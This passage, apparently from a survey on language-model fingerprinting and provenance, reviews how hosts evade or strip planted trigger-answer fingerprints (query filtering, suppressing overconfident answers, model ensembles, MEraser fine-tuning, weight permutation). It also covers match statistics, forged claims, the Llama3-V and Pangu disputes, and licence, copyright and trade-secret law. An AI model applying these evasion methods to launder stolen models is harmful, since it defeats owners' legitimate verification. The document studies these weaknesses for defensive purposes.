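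The ten schemes include a version of the hedgehog fingerprint, Chain & Hash, Perinucleus, FPEdit and MergePrint. ImF plants fairly long answers that suit their questions, and EditMF plants facts about invented novels. ProFLingo and RoFL don't change the weights. They search for strings of text that draw an odd answer from one model but not from others. The tenth scheme is a watermark limited to answers on one subject, in this case healthcare.

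| Scheme | Queries evaded, headline figure | Queries evaded, detailed tests | Loss of quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedgehog version | 100% | 100% | Under 5% |
| Chain & Hash | 100% | 95% | Under 6% |
| Perinucleus | 100% | 100% | Under 5% |
| ImF | 100% | 100% | 5–10% |
| FPEdit | 100% | About 90% | About 10% |
| EditMF | 94% | About 95% (Qwen), 70% (Llama) | Almost none |
| MergePrint | 100% | 100% | None |
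| ProFLingo | 100% | 100% | None |
| RoFL | 100% | 100% | None |
| Healthcare watermark | 65% | 65% | 8% |

The detailed figures for the schemes with planted answers come from looser matching rules, which favour the owner. The headline figures for Chain & Hash and FPEdit are higher, probably because they reflect a stricter rule or stronger interference.

These figures are shares of queries, so a high one does not always mean that the owner's test fails. With 128 Chain & Hash pairs, the remaining 5% is about six matches, and the scheme's designers require only two, although they set that threshold for ten questions and an owner with 128 should require more. The watermark held up better, with about 35% of answers still passing a test that an unrelated model should pass 1% of the time. If the answers are independent, 100 of them would give about 35 passes where chance predicts one, which is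 very strong evidence. Nasery and colleagues accept that an owner could combine queries in this way, but warn that the host might notice the subject of the questions and block queries about it.

### Four shared weaknesses

Seven of the schemes train the model to give a fixed answer and then check for that answer. The host controls the text as the service produces it, so it can disturb the model's preferred answer without knowing that anyone planted it. The schemes' designers had assumed that a host would need to know the answer to interfere with it. Looser matching helps the owner. Against the hedgehog version, the simplest interference stopped about 80% of matches when the reply had to begin with the planted answer, but only 38% when a keyword anywhere in the reply counted. More elaborate interference stopped 87.5% under the looser rule.

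A model that has memorised a pair gives the planted answer with far more confidence than it gives most ordinary answers. The host can therefore interfere only with suspiciously confident answers, rather than making the whole service worse for customers, which keeps many of the losses in the table small. Owners cannot avoid this by planting the pairs less firmly, because weakly learned pairs are the first to disappear in ordinary fine-tuning. FPEdit's edits produce less overconfidence, and hiding them reduced the model's quality by about a tenth.

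ProFLingo, RoFL and MergePrint use automated search to find their queries, which produces strings that no customer would type. Their tests rely on the host answering every query. Nasery and colleagues could separate RoFL's queries from real customers' almost perfectly, so a host could refuse RoFL's queries and still answer nearly all of its customers'.

*The Fingerprinting Paradox* (2026) reports the same problem in related tests that check whether someone has tampered with a model. After a host filtered out the queries it could detect, five such tests needed between 2,589 and 151,400 queries for a 95% chance of seeing ten changed answers. Testing with ordinary inputs would have taken about a tenth as many.

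The healthcare watermark avoids all three weaknesses, since it has no fixed answer and works with ordinary questions. It depends on the host being unable to learn its secret preference for certain words, but that preference leaked into text outside healthcare. When a marked model wrote on no particular subject, about 35% of the texts passed the watermark test at the 1% level. A host can learn part of the preference from such texts and counteract it. Doing so raised the median p-value of the owner's test from about 10⁻¹¹ to about 0.05. Perinucleus also leaks in this way.

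The study covers chat models, not reasoning models or models that use tools, and it attacks only black-box tests.

### Removing trigger pairs from the weights

*MEraser* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) removes the planted trigger-answer pairs from the model. The attacker has the weights but does not know the triggers, the answers or which part of the model stores them. The attacker aims to keep over 90% of the model's accuracy and spend less than 10% of the original training cost.

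The team planted the hedgehog fingerprint, UTF and Chain & Hash in three models with 7 billion weights each. All nine combinations had an FSR of 100% before the attack and 0% afterwards. The attack used 900 examples in two short rounds of fine-tuning, the first to disrupt memorised associations in general and the second to repair the damage. Ordinary fine-tuning on 6,000 conversations left the hedgehog fingerprint in Llama 2 7B at an FSR of 100%. An attacker can break a narrow, memorised association without finding it first, so the secrecy that designers of trigger pairs had relied on does not protect against this attack.

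How much removal harmed the model depended on the fingerprinting scheme. Zhang and colleagues measured perplexity, which shows how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 5 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. Removing the UTF and Chain & Hash fingerprints left perplexity lower than in the marked models, which suggests that adding the fingerprints had done some harm. Removing the hedgehog fingerprint raised perplexity from 4.8 to 7.3 in Llama 2 7B and from 4.3 to 9.1 in AmberChat 7B, although benchmark scores fell only slightly. Another comparison in the same paper gives Llama 2's perplexity after removal as 4.7, so the size of the damage is uncertain.

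The attack also worked when Fu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tried it in *Inhibitory Attacks on Backdoor-based Fingerprinting for Large Language Models*. It defeated between 90% and 100% of the queries for hedgehog, Chain & Hash and ImF fingerprints in Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. However, they had to change the training settings for each scheme. A thief who doesn't know which scheme the owner used would have trouble choosing the settings, and couldn't easily check whether the removal had worked without the triggers.

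### Several models behind one service

Fu and colleagues mainly study a service that combines several models to produce each answer. The attacker in their study holds a group of models, each with a different fingerprint, and knows none of the triggers or planted answers. The attacker wants the combined service to fail every owner's fingerprint test and perform at least as well as the best model in the group.

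Fingerprint tests assume that a single model is answering. In a group, the other models will favour something else over the planted answer.

Fu and colleagues tested two ways of combining a fingerprinted main model with two helper models. They used six main models in turn, each with ten fingerprint pairs from one of three schemes. The first method combines the models' scores for each token, and it suppressed every planted answer in all 18 combinations of main model and scheme. The second method chooses among complete answers. On average it suppressed 98% of hedgehog answers, all Chain & Hash answers and 78% of ImF answers, which read more like ordinary text. It did worse when all three models carried fingerprints of the same type.

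On six benchmarks, the token-by-token method did at least as well as the best single model in the group, but the host must run three models for each answer.

Nasery and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the attacker has no other model of equal quality. That assumption is partly reasonable here, because Fu and colleagues chose the two best-performing marked models as helpers, and a thief who had those might not need a third. But companies also combine models for ordinary reasons, so a failed test may have an innocent cause. An existing method for combining models, which was not designed to hide fingerprints, suppressed from none to all of the planted answers, depending on the models and the scheme.

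### How designers have replied

Some newer schemes depend less on the exact wording of the suspect model's reply. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026), for example, has the model choose among fixed answers. However, it builds its queries with the same kind of automated search as RoFL, which tends to produce text that a host can recognise.

Other designers have made the queries look natural. *SIF* (2026), which covers models that handle both images and text, shows that a host can easily detect the abnormal queries or answers of earlier schemes, and proposes fingerprints that resemble normal use. *Construction-Driven Injection* (2026) requires fingerprints to withstand, among other threats, a host that filters odd queries. Natural queries alone are not enough, since Chain & Hash, Perinucleus, ImF and EditMF used them and failed because their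 answers were fixed. The sentence-structure scheme of Sun and colleagues needs neither odd queries nor fixed answers.

Another reply is that evasion still harms the thief if it makes the stolen model's answers worse. Looser matching rules increase this harm by forcing the host to interfere more. Hiding FPEdit's marks reduced the model's quality by about a tenth, which Javaheri and colleagues estimate is probably too much for a commercial service. The argument fails for schemes with odd queries, which a host can block with almost no loss of quality, and for combined models, which may give better answers than the stolen model alone.

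*iSeal* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) proposes the most elaborate defence. A registration authority gives the owner a secret key, which generates a small network called an encoder. The encoder scrambles text, and the owner trains the model to unscramble it. In a dispute, a judge scrambles a passage, sends it to the suspect service and measures how closely the reply resembles the original. The encoder is not part of the model, so someone who steals the weights does not get it. The judge uses a new passage each time, so revealing a scrambled passage and its original in one case should not spoil the next test.

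The model also learns to give its answer in an error-correcting code, which adds redundant symbols. If the code turns *n* symbols into *N*, the judge can recover the original exactly as long as the number of altered symbols, *t*, satisfies

$$t \le \left\lfloor \frac{N-n}{2} \right\rfloor$$

With 20 symbols encoded as 40, for example, the judge can correct up to ten changes. If the thief makes more, the judge can still accept a reply that is similar enough.

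Xiong and colleagues report that their fingerprint had a 100% success rate on 12 models against more than ten attacks, including fine-tuning, quantization, training the model to forget a disclosed pair, and deleting or replacing words in its replies. Adding the fingerprint lowered the average benchmark score from 64% to 55% for Mistral 7B and by one to three percentage points for three other models.

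The mathematical guarantee covers altered symbols but not a refusal to answer. Scrambled text looks nothing like a customer's question, so iSeal may be vulnerable to the filtering that defeated RoFL. The scheme also needs a judge and a registry that both sides can trust. In the tests that Xiong and colleagues describe as adaptive, an outsider tries to trigger the fingerprint by guessing at the key. These tests don't check whether the host could hide the fingerprint.

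Nasery and colleagues tested the ten older schemes much harder, using attackers who knew each design and tailored their methods to it. Their study, *MEraser* and the work on combined models all left out iSeal and the 2026 schemes described here, so the evidence for these defences comes from their own designers. Some of the designers' assumptions also favour the defence. *Construction-Driven Injection* assumes an attacker who may suspect a fingerprint but does not know its form. *SIF* argues that removal is unrealistic because the owner sends only a few secret, varied queries and can mix them with normal traffic.

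### What an examiner can find in the weights

In the studies by Nasery and colleagues and Fu and colleagues, the hosts interfere with queries and answers but leave the weights unchanged. An examiner who obtained the weights could run the model without that interference, and the planted answers should return. Zhang and colleagues, who designed AttnDiff, assume that the examiner has such access to a released or seized model.

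*MEraser* removes planted pairs from the weights, but training on 900 examples should barely disturb natural fingerprints, since some survive further training on hundreds of billions of tokens. Franklin Maps similarly deleted its rival's trap streets but left the copied road alignments. To get past an examiner, a thief would also have to disguise the rest of the model.

Reordering a model's hidden units can disguise its origin without changing its output, as can a transformation of the attention weights described in *SELF* (2025). In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) shuffled the hidden units in fine-tuned versions of four public models. Plain cosine similarity with each base model fell by more than 0.93, while their own score, based on products of weight matrices, changed by less than one ten-millionth. In a similar test by Tang and colleagues, plain cosine similarity fell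 below 0.1, but the HuRef, REEF, AttnDiff and TrFP scores all stayed above 0.99.

Changes of architecture are harder for fingerprint tests to handle, because some tests, including Thakur and Khoury's, can only compare two models of the same shape. *FNF* (2026) gives the example of Solar 10.7B, which reuses the weights of Mistral 7B but has 48 layers instead of 32.

Two of these teams also tried to defeat their own tests. Tang and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows everything about TrFP except the owner's private questions. The attacker retrained two models to look unrelated to their sources. The similarity fell towards −1 on the attacker's own questions but stayed above the threshold of 0.5 on the owner's. Stronger attacks lowered the latter only a little further and did increasing damage to the models. Thakur and Khoury attacked small networks that were not language models. Lowering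 the test's score to the threshold reduced the networks' performance by only 1.5%, while lowering it reliably below the threshold reduced performance by 12%. Nasery and colleagues left attacks on white-box tests for future work, and Tang and colleagues say that TrFP still needs testing against stronger adaptive attacks.

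## How strong a match is as evidence

An operator accused of running someone else's model can reply that the match is a coincidence, or that the accuser found odd answers in the model and only then called them a fingerprint. Probability calculations can show that coincidence is implausible, and dated records can rule out some kinds of forgery. Both kinds of evidence depend on assumptions that a careless accuser can easily violate.

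### Chance matches

Suppose an owner has 32 trigger queries, and an unrelated model gives the planted answer to each with a probability of 1%. If the matches are independent, the probability of *k* or more is

$$P(X\ge k)=\sum_{j=k}^{32}\binom{32}{j}\,0.01^{\,j}\,0.99^{\,32-j}$$

The probability of four or more matches by chance is about 0.0003. That is strong evidence if the owner tests a single suspect, but much weaker if the owner scans a whole repository. Hugging Face hosted about 2.9 million models in July 2026 (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026, *modelDNA*). Among that many unrelated models, about 830 would have four or more matches by chance.

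Requiring more matches removes these false matches but also misses some real derivatives. The last column of the table is for a derivative in which each mark had a 0.3 probability of surviving fine-tuning.

| Matches required | Chance for one unrelated model | False matches expected among 2.9 million | Chance of detecting the derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 in 3,500 | 830 | 99% |
| 5 | 1 in 62,000 | 47 | 98% |
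| 6 | 1 in 1.4 million | 2 | 95% |
| 7 | 1 in 37 million | 0.08 | 89% |
| 8 | 1 in 1.2 billion | 0.002 | 79% |

After losing 70% of its marks, the derivative still gives nearly ten matches on average, so a threshold of eight detects it about four times in five. These figures depend heavily on the 1% estimate. If the true chance per query is 2%, an unrelated model reaches eight matches about once in 6 million tests, 200 times as often as at 1%.

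The probability that a match is correct also depends on why the owner tested that model. Suppose 290 of the 2.9 million models are real derivatives. A scan with a threshold of four would find about 288 of them along with the 830 false matches, so only about a quarter of the models it flagged would be derivatives. Now suppose the owner tests just one service, which it already believes has a one in ten chance of being a copy because a former employee said it was one. Four matches would raise that probability to 99.7%. An owner who finds suspects by scanning can gain much of the same confidence by testing them again with 32 new queries, which would probably eliminate every false match.

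Repeating the same questions makes a false match more likely. Russinovich and colleagues accept two matches out of ten questions and assume that an unrelated model has a 0.1% chance of matching each one. At that rate, a single pass through the questions gives a false match about once in 22,000 tests. But some of their fine-tuned models needed many passes before the fingerprint showed, and one needed 270. If the model samples a new answer each time, an unrelated model would match two of the ten questions 2.4% of the time within 25 passes and 72% of the time within 270. A fingerprint faint enough to need 270 passes produces about seven matches in 2,700 answers, compared with two or three for an unrelated model. The 0.1% figure is cautious, since the rates they measured before planting the fingerprint ranged from about one in 80 million to one in 2,000. Still, an owner who plans to repeat the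 questions needs a higher threshold.

### Why chance matches cluster

The weakest assumption in these calculations is that accidental matches are independent. Whatever makes a model give one planted answer by accident may also make it give others. For example, the planted answers may all be the same word, or the queries may share a style that some models treat in the same unusual way. *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2025) cites research showing that models of different origin often give nearly identical answers to open-ended prompts.

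A small group of unrelated models that match often can make the estimated chance of a false match far too low. Suppose that one unrelated model in a thousand has learned a behavior that makes it match 30% of the queries. The average match rate across all unrelated models rises only from 1% to 1.03%, which an owner would hardly notice. But the chance that a random unrelated model gives eight or more matches rises from one in 1.2 billion to about one in 1,300, and a scan of 2.9 million models would give about 2,300 false matches.

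Owners can reduce this problem by using queries on different subjects with different answers. They should also run the complete set on many unrelated models and check how often several matches occur together, because the average match rate per query doesn't show this. Chain & Hash adds another safeguard by using a hash to pick each answer from a list of 256, without regard to what models tend to say. A model that always replied with something from the list would therefore have a 1/256 chance of matching on each question. But if the hash picks a popular reply such as "Sure", many unrelated models may match on the same question.

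### What zero false matches can show

Researchers often report that no unrelated model matched their fingerprint. If the true false-match rate is *f*, the probability of seeing no false matches in *N* independent tests is (1 − *f*)ᴺ. Setting this probability to 5% gives the highest rate reasonably compatible with seeing none, which is roughly 3/*N* when *N* is large. Yamabe and colleagues tested MergePrint on seven unmarked models without a false match, which is compatible with a rate as high as 35%. Bin Adil and Aamir found none in 107 comparisons, which they say means only "no errors at this scale". Their result would be compatible with a rate of up to 2.8% if the comparisons were independent, but the true limit is higher because many of them involve the same models.

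A researcher would need about three million unrelated models, slightly more than Hugging Face has, to show by counting alone that the false-match rate is below one in a million. Claims of very small rates therefore have to rest on something other than counting, such as the independence assumed in the table above or randomness that the tester controls (for example, a watermark's secret key).

Some methods have far higher error rates. The method in *One Token Is Enough* (2026) identifies models from the probabilities of their single-token answers. With the threshold set so that the two error rates were equal, it wrongly matched 7.3% of 27,060 pairs of different models and missed 7.3% of genuine matches.

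An individual match can be much stronger evidence than that average suggests. The company Writer markets Palmyra X5 as its own model, but the distance between Palmyra X5 and Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 235B was 0.141, almost the same as the median distance between two samples of the same model (0.140). Different models were usually much further apart. *One Token Is Enough* presents this as a statistical finding about what the service returned and allows for innocent explanations.

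Results nearer the threshold are harder to interpret, because about the same distance can point to the right family or the wrong one. Cogito v2.1, whose developer started from a DeepSeek model, was closest to three DeepSeek models, at distances of 0.268 to 0.308. Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super, which Nvidia built from Llama 3.3, was 0.303 from Qwen models and further from every Llama model.

### Forged claims

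A dishonest claimant can question someone else's model until it finds several odd answers, then list them with their queries and say that it planted them. The model will pass the test with a perfect score. The calculations above for a coincidental match do not apply, because the claimant chose which queries to list after seeing the answers.

Xiong and colleagues object to natural fingerprints because anyone who can query a model can extract its distinctive features and claim them. They also warn against letting every claimant inspect a suspect's weights, because people could make false claims to steal the model. A claimant who compares weights must at least produce a matching model. But the claimant could have downloaded that model from the accused developer, so the court would still have to find out who had it first.

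Chain & Hash makes forgery harder by computing each answer from a hash of the entire question set, so changing one question changes all the answers. Russinovich and colleagues calculate that a forger's chance of getting all *k* answers right is at most (1/256)ᵏ, or about one in 10²⁴ for ten questions.

However, their test requires only two correct answers out of ten. At their assumed chance rate, about one question set in 22,000 passes by luck. A forger could record a model's answers to a few hundred questions, then regroup the questions and recompute the hashes until a set passed. This would take no further queries and very little time. Requiring all ten answers would prevent it, but a genuine owner would then lose its case if fine-tuning changed even one answer. A better defence is to prove that the question set existed before the forger could have seen the model.

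### Committing to the queries in advance

Before releasing the model, the owner combines each query *x*ᵢ and its answer *y*ᵢ with a long random number *r*ᵢ and publishes the hash

$$c_i=H(x_i\,\|\,y_i\,\|\,r_i)$$

where *H* is a standard hash function and ‖ means joining the texts together. The hash reveals nothing useful about the pair, and the random number stops outsiders from guessing the query by hashing likely candidates. In a dispute, the owner discloses the pair and the number, and anyone can recompute the hash. Since nobody can feasibly find a different pair with the same hash, the owner cannot replace a query that failed with one that works. Someone who searches a released model for odd answers is too late to publish a hash dated before its release.

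Committing to each pair separately lets the owner disclose a few and keep the others secret. Secrecy matters because a thief can train the model to forget a pair shown in court, as Xiong and colleagues point out. Anyone can also train a disclosed pair into an innocent company's model, so later matches on that pair are weak evidence.

Separate commitments let a claimant cheat in another way, by disclosing only the successes. A claimant could commit to 3,200 arbitrary pairs, of which about 32 would match an unrelated model at a chance rate of 1%, and disclose only those 32. It could also file thousands of lists and disclose only one that passes by chance. With 32 queries and a threshold of four matches, about one arbitrary list in 3,500 would pass. The owner should therefore publish the number of pairs and the threshold along with the hashes, and let the judge pick which pairs to test. A registry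 could limit the number of lists per model.

A dated hash also doesn't show who trained the model. Someone could search a public base model for odd answers, publish a dated hash of them, and claim every later derivative. Russinovich and colleagues propose settling competing claims by testing the earliest public version. Suppose Alice publishes a model, Bob fine-tunes it and adds his own mark, and Carol builds on Bob's version. Carol's model may contain both marks, but Alice can show that her mark was already in Bob's version, while Bob can't find his in Alice's original.

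This rule works only if the earlier versions are still available. It also favours a thief who steals a model, marks it and publishes it before the owner has released or registered anything. In iSeal, the registry picks each owner's key at random, so a claimant can't choose one to fit an existing model. The registry would still need a way to check that whoever registers a model has the right to do so.

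### Llama3-V and the bamboo slips

The Llama3-V dispute involved a model with no planted fingerprint. On 29 May 2024, three students released Llama3-V, which they said could outperform OpenAI's GPT-4V and cost only $500 to train. TechNode reports that users soon noticed its resemblance to MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, a model from Tsinghua University and the company ModelBest. Llama3-V's code was very similar, with some variables renamed, and its tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, included special symbols that ModelBest had added.

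This showed that the students had reused code, but they could still have trained their own weights. A general similarity between the weights would not have settled the matter either. According to Shine's *Stanford AI team apologizes for plagiarizing Chinese university's model*, both models were built on Meta's open-weight Llama 3, so they would have had much in common anyway. The accusers needed to find a shared trait that MiniCPM had not inherited from Llama 3.

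The evidence came from the Tsinghua Bamboo Slips, a collection of texts written on bamboo between 475 and 221 BC. The MiniCPM team had spent months scanning the slips and labelling each character, and had never published the data. Llama3-V could also read the characters, and it made the same mistakes as MiniCPM's model. The slips had worked as an unplanned copy trap. As in the old directory cases, the shared mistakes were evidence of copying, because a developer who had learned to read the script from other images would not be expected to misread the same characters in the same way. Someone who had secretly obtained the data might reproduce errors in its labels, but that would also have been misuse. Neither TechNode nor Shine reports how many characters were tested or how many mistakes were shared, so the strength of the match can't be calculated.

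Two of the students, Siddharth Sharma and Aksh Garg, apologised on 4 June, six days after the release, according to Caixin Global's *Stanford Students Apologize After Being Accused of Copying Chinese AI Model* (2024). They withdrew the model, accepted responsibility for not checking whether it was original, and said that the third student, Mustafa Aljadery, had written the code. Yicai Global quotes Sharma as saying that they asked Aljadery for proof of originality and the training code but received no response. The apology ended the dispute, but it came from people who said they had not done the copying themselves.

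### miqu-1-70b

Identifying miqu-1-70b as a leaked Mistral model depended less on technical evidence, because Mistral confirmed that the model was its own. Tests on the weights alone could have pointed to the wrong company. Zhu and colleagues correctly linked miqu to Meta's Llama 2 70B, but that link could not show that Mistral had produced the leaked version, because only Mistral and its partners had that version to compare with. Mistral's confirmation was credible because it had little reason to invent an embarrassing leak and no other company claimed the model. If the uploader had claimed to have made the model, Mistral would have needed a dated record to show that it had the model first.

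### Pangu Pro MoE and the 0.927 correlation

On 30 June 2025, Huawei published Pangu Pro MoE, a model with 72 billion parameters. It is a mixture of experts (MoE), which means each layer contains several alternative blocks and uses only some of them for each token. Four days later, a group calling itself HonestAGI alleged that Huawei had "upcycled" the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, meaning that it had started the larger model from the smaller one's weights and continued training.

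Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, set out the evidence. Each layer of a language model has four attention matrices, called Q, K, V and O. For each matrix, the method computes the standard deviation of its weights, *σ*, which measures how widely they vary. This gives one number per layer, and the method then correlates the two models' sequences:

$$\rho=\operatorname{corr}\left[(\sigma^{A}_1,\dots,\sigma^{A}_L),\;(\sigma^{B}_1,\dots,\sigma^{B}_L)\right]$$

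For Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B, the correlation was 0.867 for Q, 0.928 for K, 0.939 for V and 0.973 for O, averaging 0.927. Among the twelve models Yoon and colleagues compared, most pairs scored between 0.3 and 0.7, and even closely related models rarely scored above 0.8. They also found similar patterns in other parts of Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B. To explain Pangu's different tokenizer, they guessed that Huawei had randomly initialized the embeddings of the unmatched tokens.

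Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the allegation the next day, saying the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", as quoted in The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*. The accusers had also found a notice in Huawei's code that read "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group". According to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*, the lab said that some basic components used open-source code from other language models and that Huawei had marked the copyright as the licences required. The notice is evidence that the models shared code, as Huawei admitted, but not that they shared weights.

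*Huawei Denies Plagiarism in Pangu AI Model* (Zhang, 2025) reports that critics soon questioned whether standard deviations were enough to show that one model came from another. The method reduces a matrix with millions of weights to a single number. The numbers for neighbouring layers are also unlikely to be independent. To compare models of different depths, Yoon and colleagues assume that these numbers change smoothly from layer to layer. If the weights of two unrelated models both vary more widely in later layers, their standard deviations will correlate strongly.

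Later measurements support the critics. In *Who Built This Model?*, Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) applied the same measure to 27 pairs of independently trained models. Thirteen pairs scored above 0.8, and five scored higher than Pangu and Qwen. The table lists some of these scores alongside the disputed one.

| Models compared | Relationship | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B and its Instruct version | Fine-tuned | 0.999 |
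| Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B | Same developer, ordinary and MoE | 0.986 |
| Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B | Same developer, different sizes | 0.984 |
| Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek 7B | Independent | 0.956 |
| Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B | Independent | 0.952 |
| **Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5-14B** | **Disputed** | **0.927** |
| Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 2 7B | Independent | 0.745 |
| Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 7B | Independent | 0.492 |

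All 20 fine-tuned models in the study scored at least 0.997 against their base. Pangu's lower score does not rule out the allegation against Huawei, because the 20 models had only ordinary fine-tuning, whereas Huawei says it trained Pangu on 13 trillion tokens. If the allegation were true, that much training on a changed architecture could well have lowered the correlation.

Zhang and Goldstein report that the same measure reaches 99.6% accuracy on the benchmark that Shao and colleagues built, and a detection rate of 99.2% with false matches held to 1%. These results are compatible with those of Chen and colleagues if most derivatives score close to 1, since a threshold of about 0.99 would then separate them from unrelated models. A score of 0.927 is well below such a threshold and within the range of unrelated pairs.

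The score adds little evidence of copying. Five of 27 unrelated pairs, or 19%, scored at least as high, so even if every upcycled model did too, the result would multiply the odds of copying by only about five. The 19% is a loose estimate because the 27 pairs come from just eight models, but the true figure would have to be far smaller to make the score convincing. By comparison, eight matches out of 32 in the first example would multiply the odds by almost a billion, provided that the queries were independent.

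Drawing on the dispute, Bin Adil and Aamir designed their tool to avoid false accusations, which they consider the worst error such a tool can make. It reports each score beside those of unrelated models and gives no verdict in borderline cases. The comparison helps only if the unrelated models are representative. Bin Adil and Aamir repeat the accusers' range of 0.3 to 0.7 for unrelated pairs, but 15 of the 27 pairs that Chen and colleagues tested scored above it.

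Zhang and Goldstein's own test would give much stronger evidence. It takes the tokens that both vocabularies contain and finds the rotation *Ũ* that best turns one model's embeddings into the other's. For unrelated models, the rotation should look random. For related ones, it should be close to no rotation at all, or to a simple reordering *P* of the *d* embedding dimensions. The p-value is approximately

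$$p\approx d!\;e^{-\operatorname{Tr}(P\tilde U^{\top})^2/2}$$

The trace, Tr, measures how well *Ũ* agrees with *P* and can be at most *d*. The factor *d*! is the number of possible reorderings. It corrects for having searched all of them, just as an owner must allow for how many models they scanned. With 4,096 dimensions, a trace of 10% of the maximum gives a p-value with more than 23,000 zeros after the decimal point. Such a result for Pangu and Qwen would be very hard to dismiss as a coincidence.

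HonestAGI's analysis disappeared from GitHub soon afterwards, although The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims* notes that an archived copy remained available. A year later, Bin Adil and Aamir wrote that neutral parties still had not been able to rerun the analysis.

### What settled two of the disputes

Huawei had published Pangu's weights, so anyone could have run other tests, and lack of access does not explain why the dispute stayed open. Metadata doesn't explain it either, since both Llama3-V and Pangu contained code from the model they were accused of copying. The renamed variables in Llama3-V suggest an attempt to hide where the code came from, while Huawei kept the copyright notice, but neither fact shows where the weights came from.

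The evidence differed most in how easily it could have arisen without copying. Shared mistakes in reading unpublished data have almost no innocent explanation, whereas a correlation of 0.927 is fairly common between unrelated models. Pangu's accusers could have strengthened their case with equally specific evidence, such as rare errors that Pangu shares only with Qwen2.5-14B and its known derivatives.

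The other two disputes ended with admissions. The students apologised within days of seeing evidence they could not explain, while Mistral faced no accusation and was confirming that its own model had leaked. Each case involved a single suspect model, which was a copy, so neither shows how often the same kind of evidence would lead to a false accusation.

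## What provenance can support in law and regulation

Building one model from another is not unlawful in itself, so a fingerprint match is only part of a legal case. A claimant also needs a right that the defendant violated, which Rural Telephone lacked in *Feist*, and a regulator needs a rule that the company broke.

### Open-weight licences

A publisher that sues over a licence must show that the defendant's product contains the licensed model, that the licence binds the defendant and that the defendant broke one of its terms. A fingerprint can show that the product contains the model. To enforce the attribution clause for Kimi K2.5, Moonshot would also have to show that the defendant is a large commercial user, because the clause applies only to such users. Evidence of the product's size is in the defendant's business records, which a court can order the defendant to produce.

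Permissive licences leave little to enforce even when two models' fingerprints match perfectly. Alibaba released Qwen2.5-14B under Apache 2.0, which lets anyone modify the model and sell the result if they pass on the licence, keep the existing notices and mark the files they changed. If Huawei had built Pangu Pro MoE from Qwen2.5-14B, as HonestAGI alleged, it might have broken the licence by omitting a notice, but not by using the weights.

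Some licences also cover a model's output. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 requires anyone who uses the model's output to train another model, and then distributes that model, to put "Llama" at the start of its name. If the new model started from other weights, comparing weights will not reveal a breach. Meta would need a watermark that the new model inherited from Llama's output, or the developer's training records.

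A contract binds only the people who agreed to it. Meta makes users accept its licence before they download Llama from Hugging Face, which creates a record of their agreement. But a developer can also get the weights from someone else's copy or a fine-tuned version without seeing the terms, and the fingerprint would still match. American open-source programmers can often avoid this problem by suing for copyright infringement instead. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a federal appeals court held that someone who ignores the conditions of an open-source licence can infringe the copyright in the software. A model publisher can use this route only if it holds copyright in the weights.

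### Copyright in the weights

No American court appears to have decided whether copyright protects a model's weights. The main argument against protection is that US copyright requires a human author, and an automatic procedure, rather than a person, sets the weights to reduce a loss. The federal appeals court in Washington confirmed the human-author requirement in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a case about a machine-made picture, and the Supreme Court declined to review it. The judge in *Alexandria Drafting* took a similar view of street alignments that resulted from a slip of the pencil.

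The argument against copyright protection for weights looks stronger than the argument for it, so publishers would be unwise to rely on copyright alone. A publisher could argue that people choose the architecture, training data and settings, and that *Feist* protects creative selection and arrangement. It could also compare weights to a compiled program, which copyright protects even though software translates it from the programmer's code. But a compiled program follows its source code line by line, and developers can't trace a given weight to a particular choice they made.

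A planted fingerprint might give a publisher a copyright claim that the weights do not, although no court has tested the idea. *KinGuard*, for example, trains a model to memorise stories about invented families. Copyright would protect such stories if a person wrote them, and copying a model that can recite them might count as copying the stories. Two European courts considered a related question in November 2025. The Munich Regional Court held that a model that had memorised song lyrics contained reproductions of them. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the English High Court held that a model that doesn't store the works it learned from is not an infringing copy of them.

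Planted fiction would also avoid the difficulty map publishers faced with invented streets, because the model's publisher never presented the fiction as fact. The claim would still cover only the stories, so a copier could remove them from the model and keep using the rest.

### Trade secrets

A company that keeps its weights private can sue under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act. It must show that it took reasonable steps to keep them secret and that the secrecy gave them value. It must also show that the defendant acquired, disclosed or used them while having reason to know that someone had obtained them improperly. A fingerprint helps prove use, but evidence for the other elements has to come from employment contracts, access controls and download records. For example, matching miqu-1-70b to Mistral's model would not have identified the employee who leaked it or shown what later users knew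 about its origin. The longer a leaked file stays on a public repository, the harder it is to argue that the weights are still secret.

Distillation is harder to fit into trade secret law, because the distiller sees only answers that the company sells to the public, and the Act does not treat reverse engineering as an improper means of acquiring a secret. The best American precedent for a model owner is probably *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020), in which a competitor used a bot to collect tens of millions of insurance quotes from a public website. The federal appeals court in Atlanta held that taking so many quotes could amount to misappropriating the secret database behind them, even though anyone could look up a single quote. A model owner could make the same argument about millions of model answers. But the bot recovered part of the database, whereas a distiller produces a different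 model that behaves similarly.

Hidden reasoning is a better candidate for protection. Many services show customers the final answer but withhold the steps that led to it, so a distiller who tricks the model into revealing those steps obtains something the company was trying to keep secret.

### Terms against distillation

OpenAI, Anthropic and other providers prohibit customers from using their models' answers to develop competing models. They depend heavily on this contract term because they probably own no copyright in the answers. Karim (2026), in *Stealing the mind of a machine*, argues that machine-written text has no human author, so under traditional doctrine a company can train on it without infringing copyright. Karim adds that distillation copies a model's behaviour, and that copyright does not protect ideas, systems or methods of operation. OpenAI's terms also assign any rights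 in an answer to the customer.

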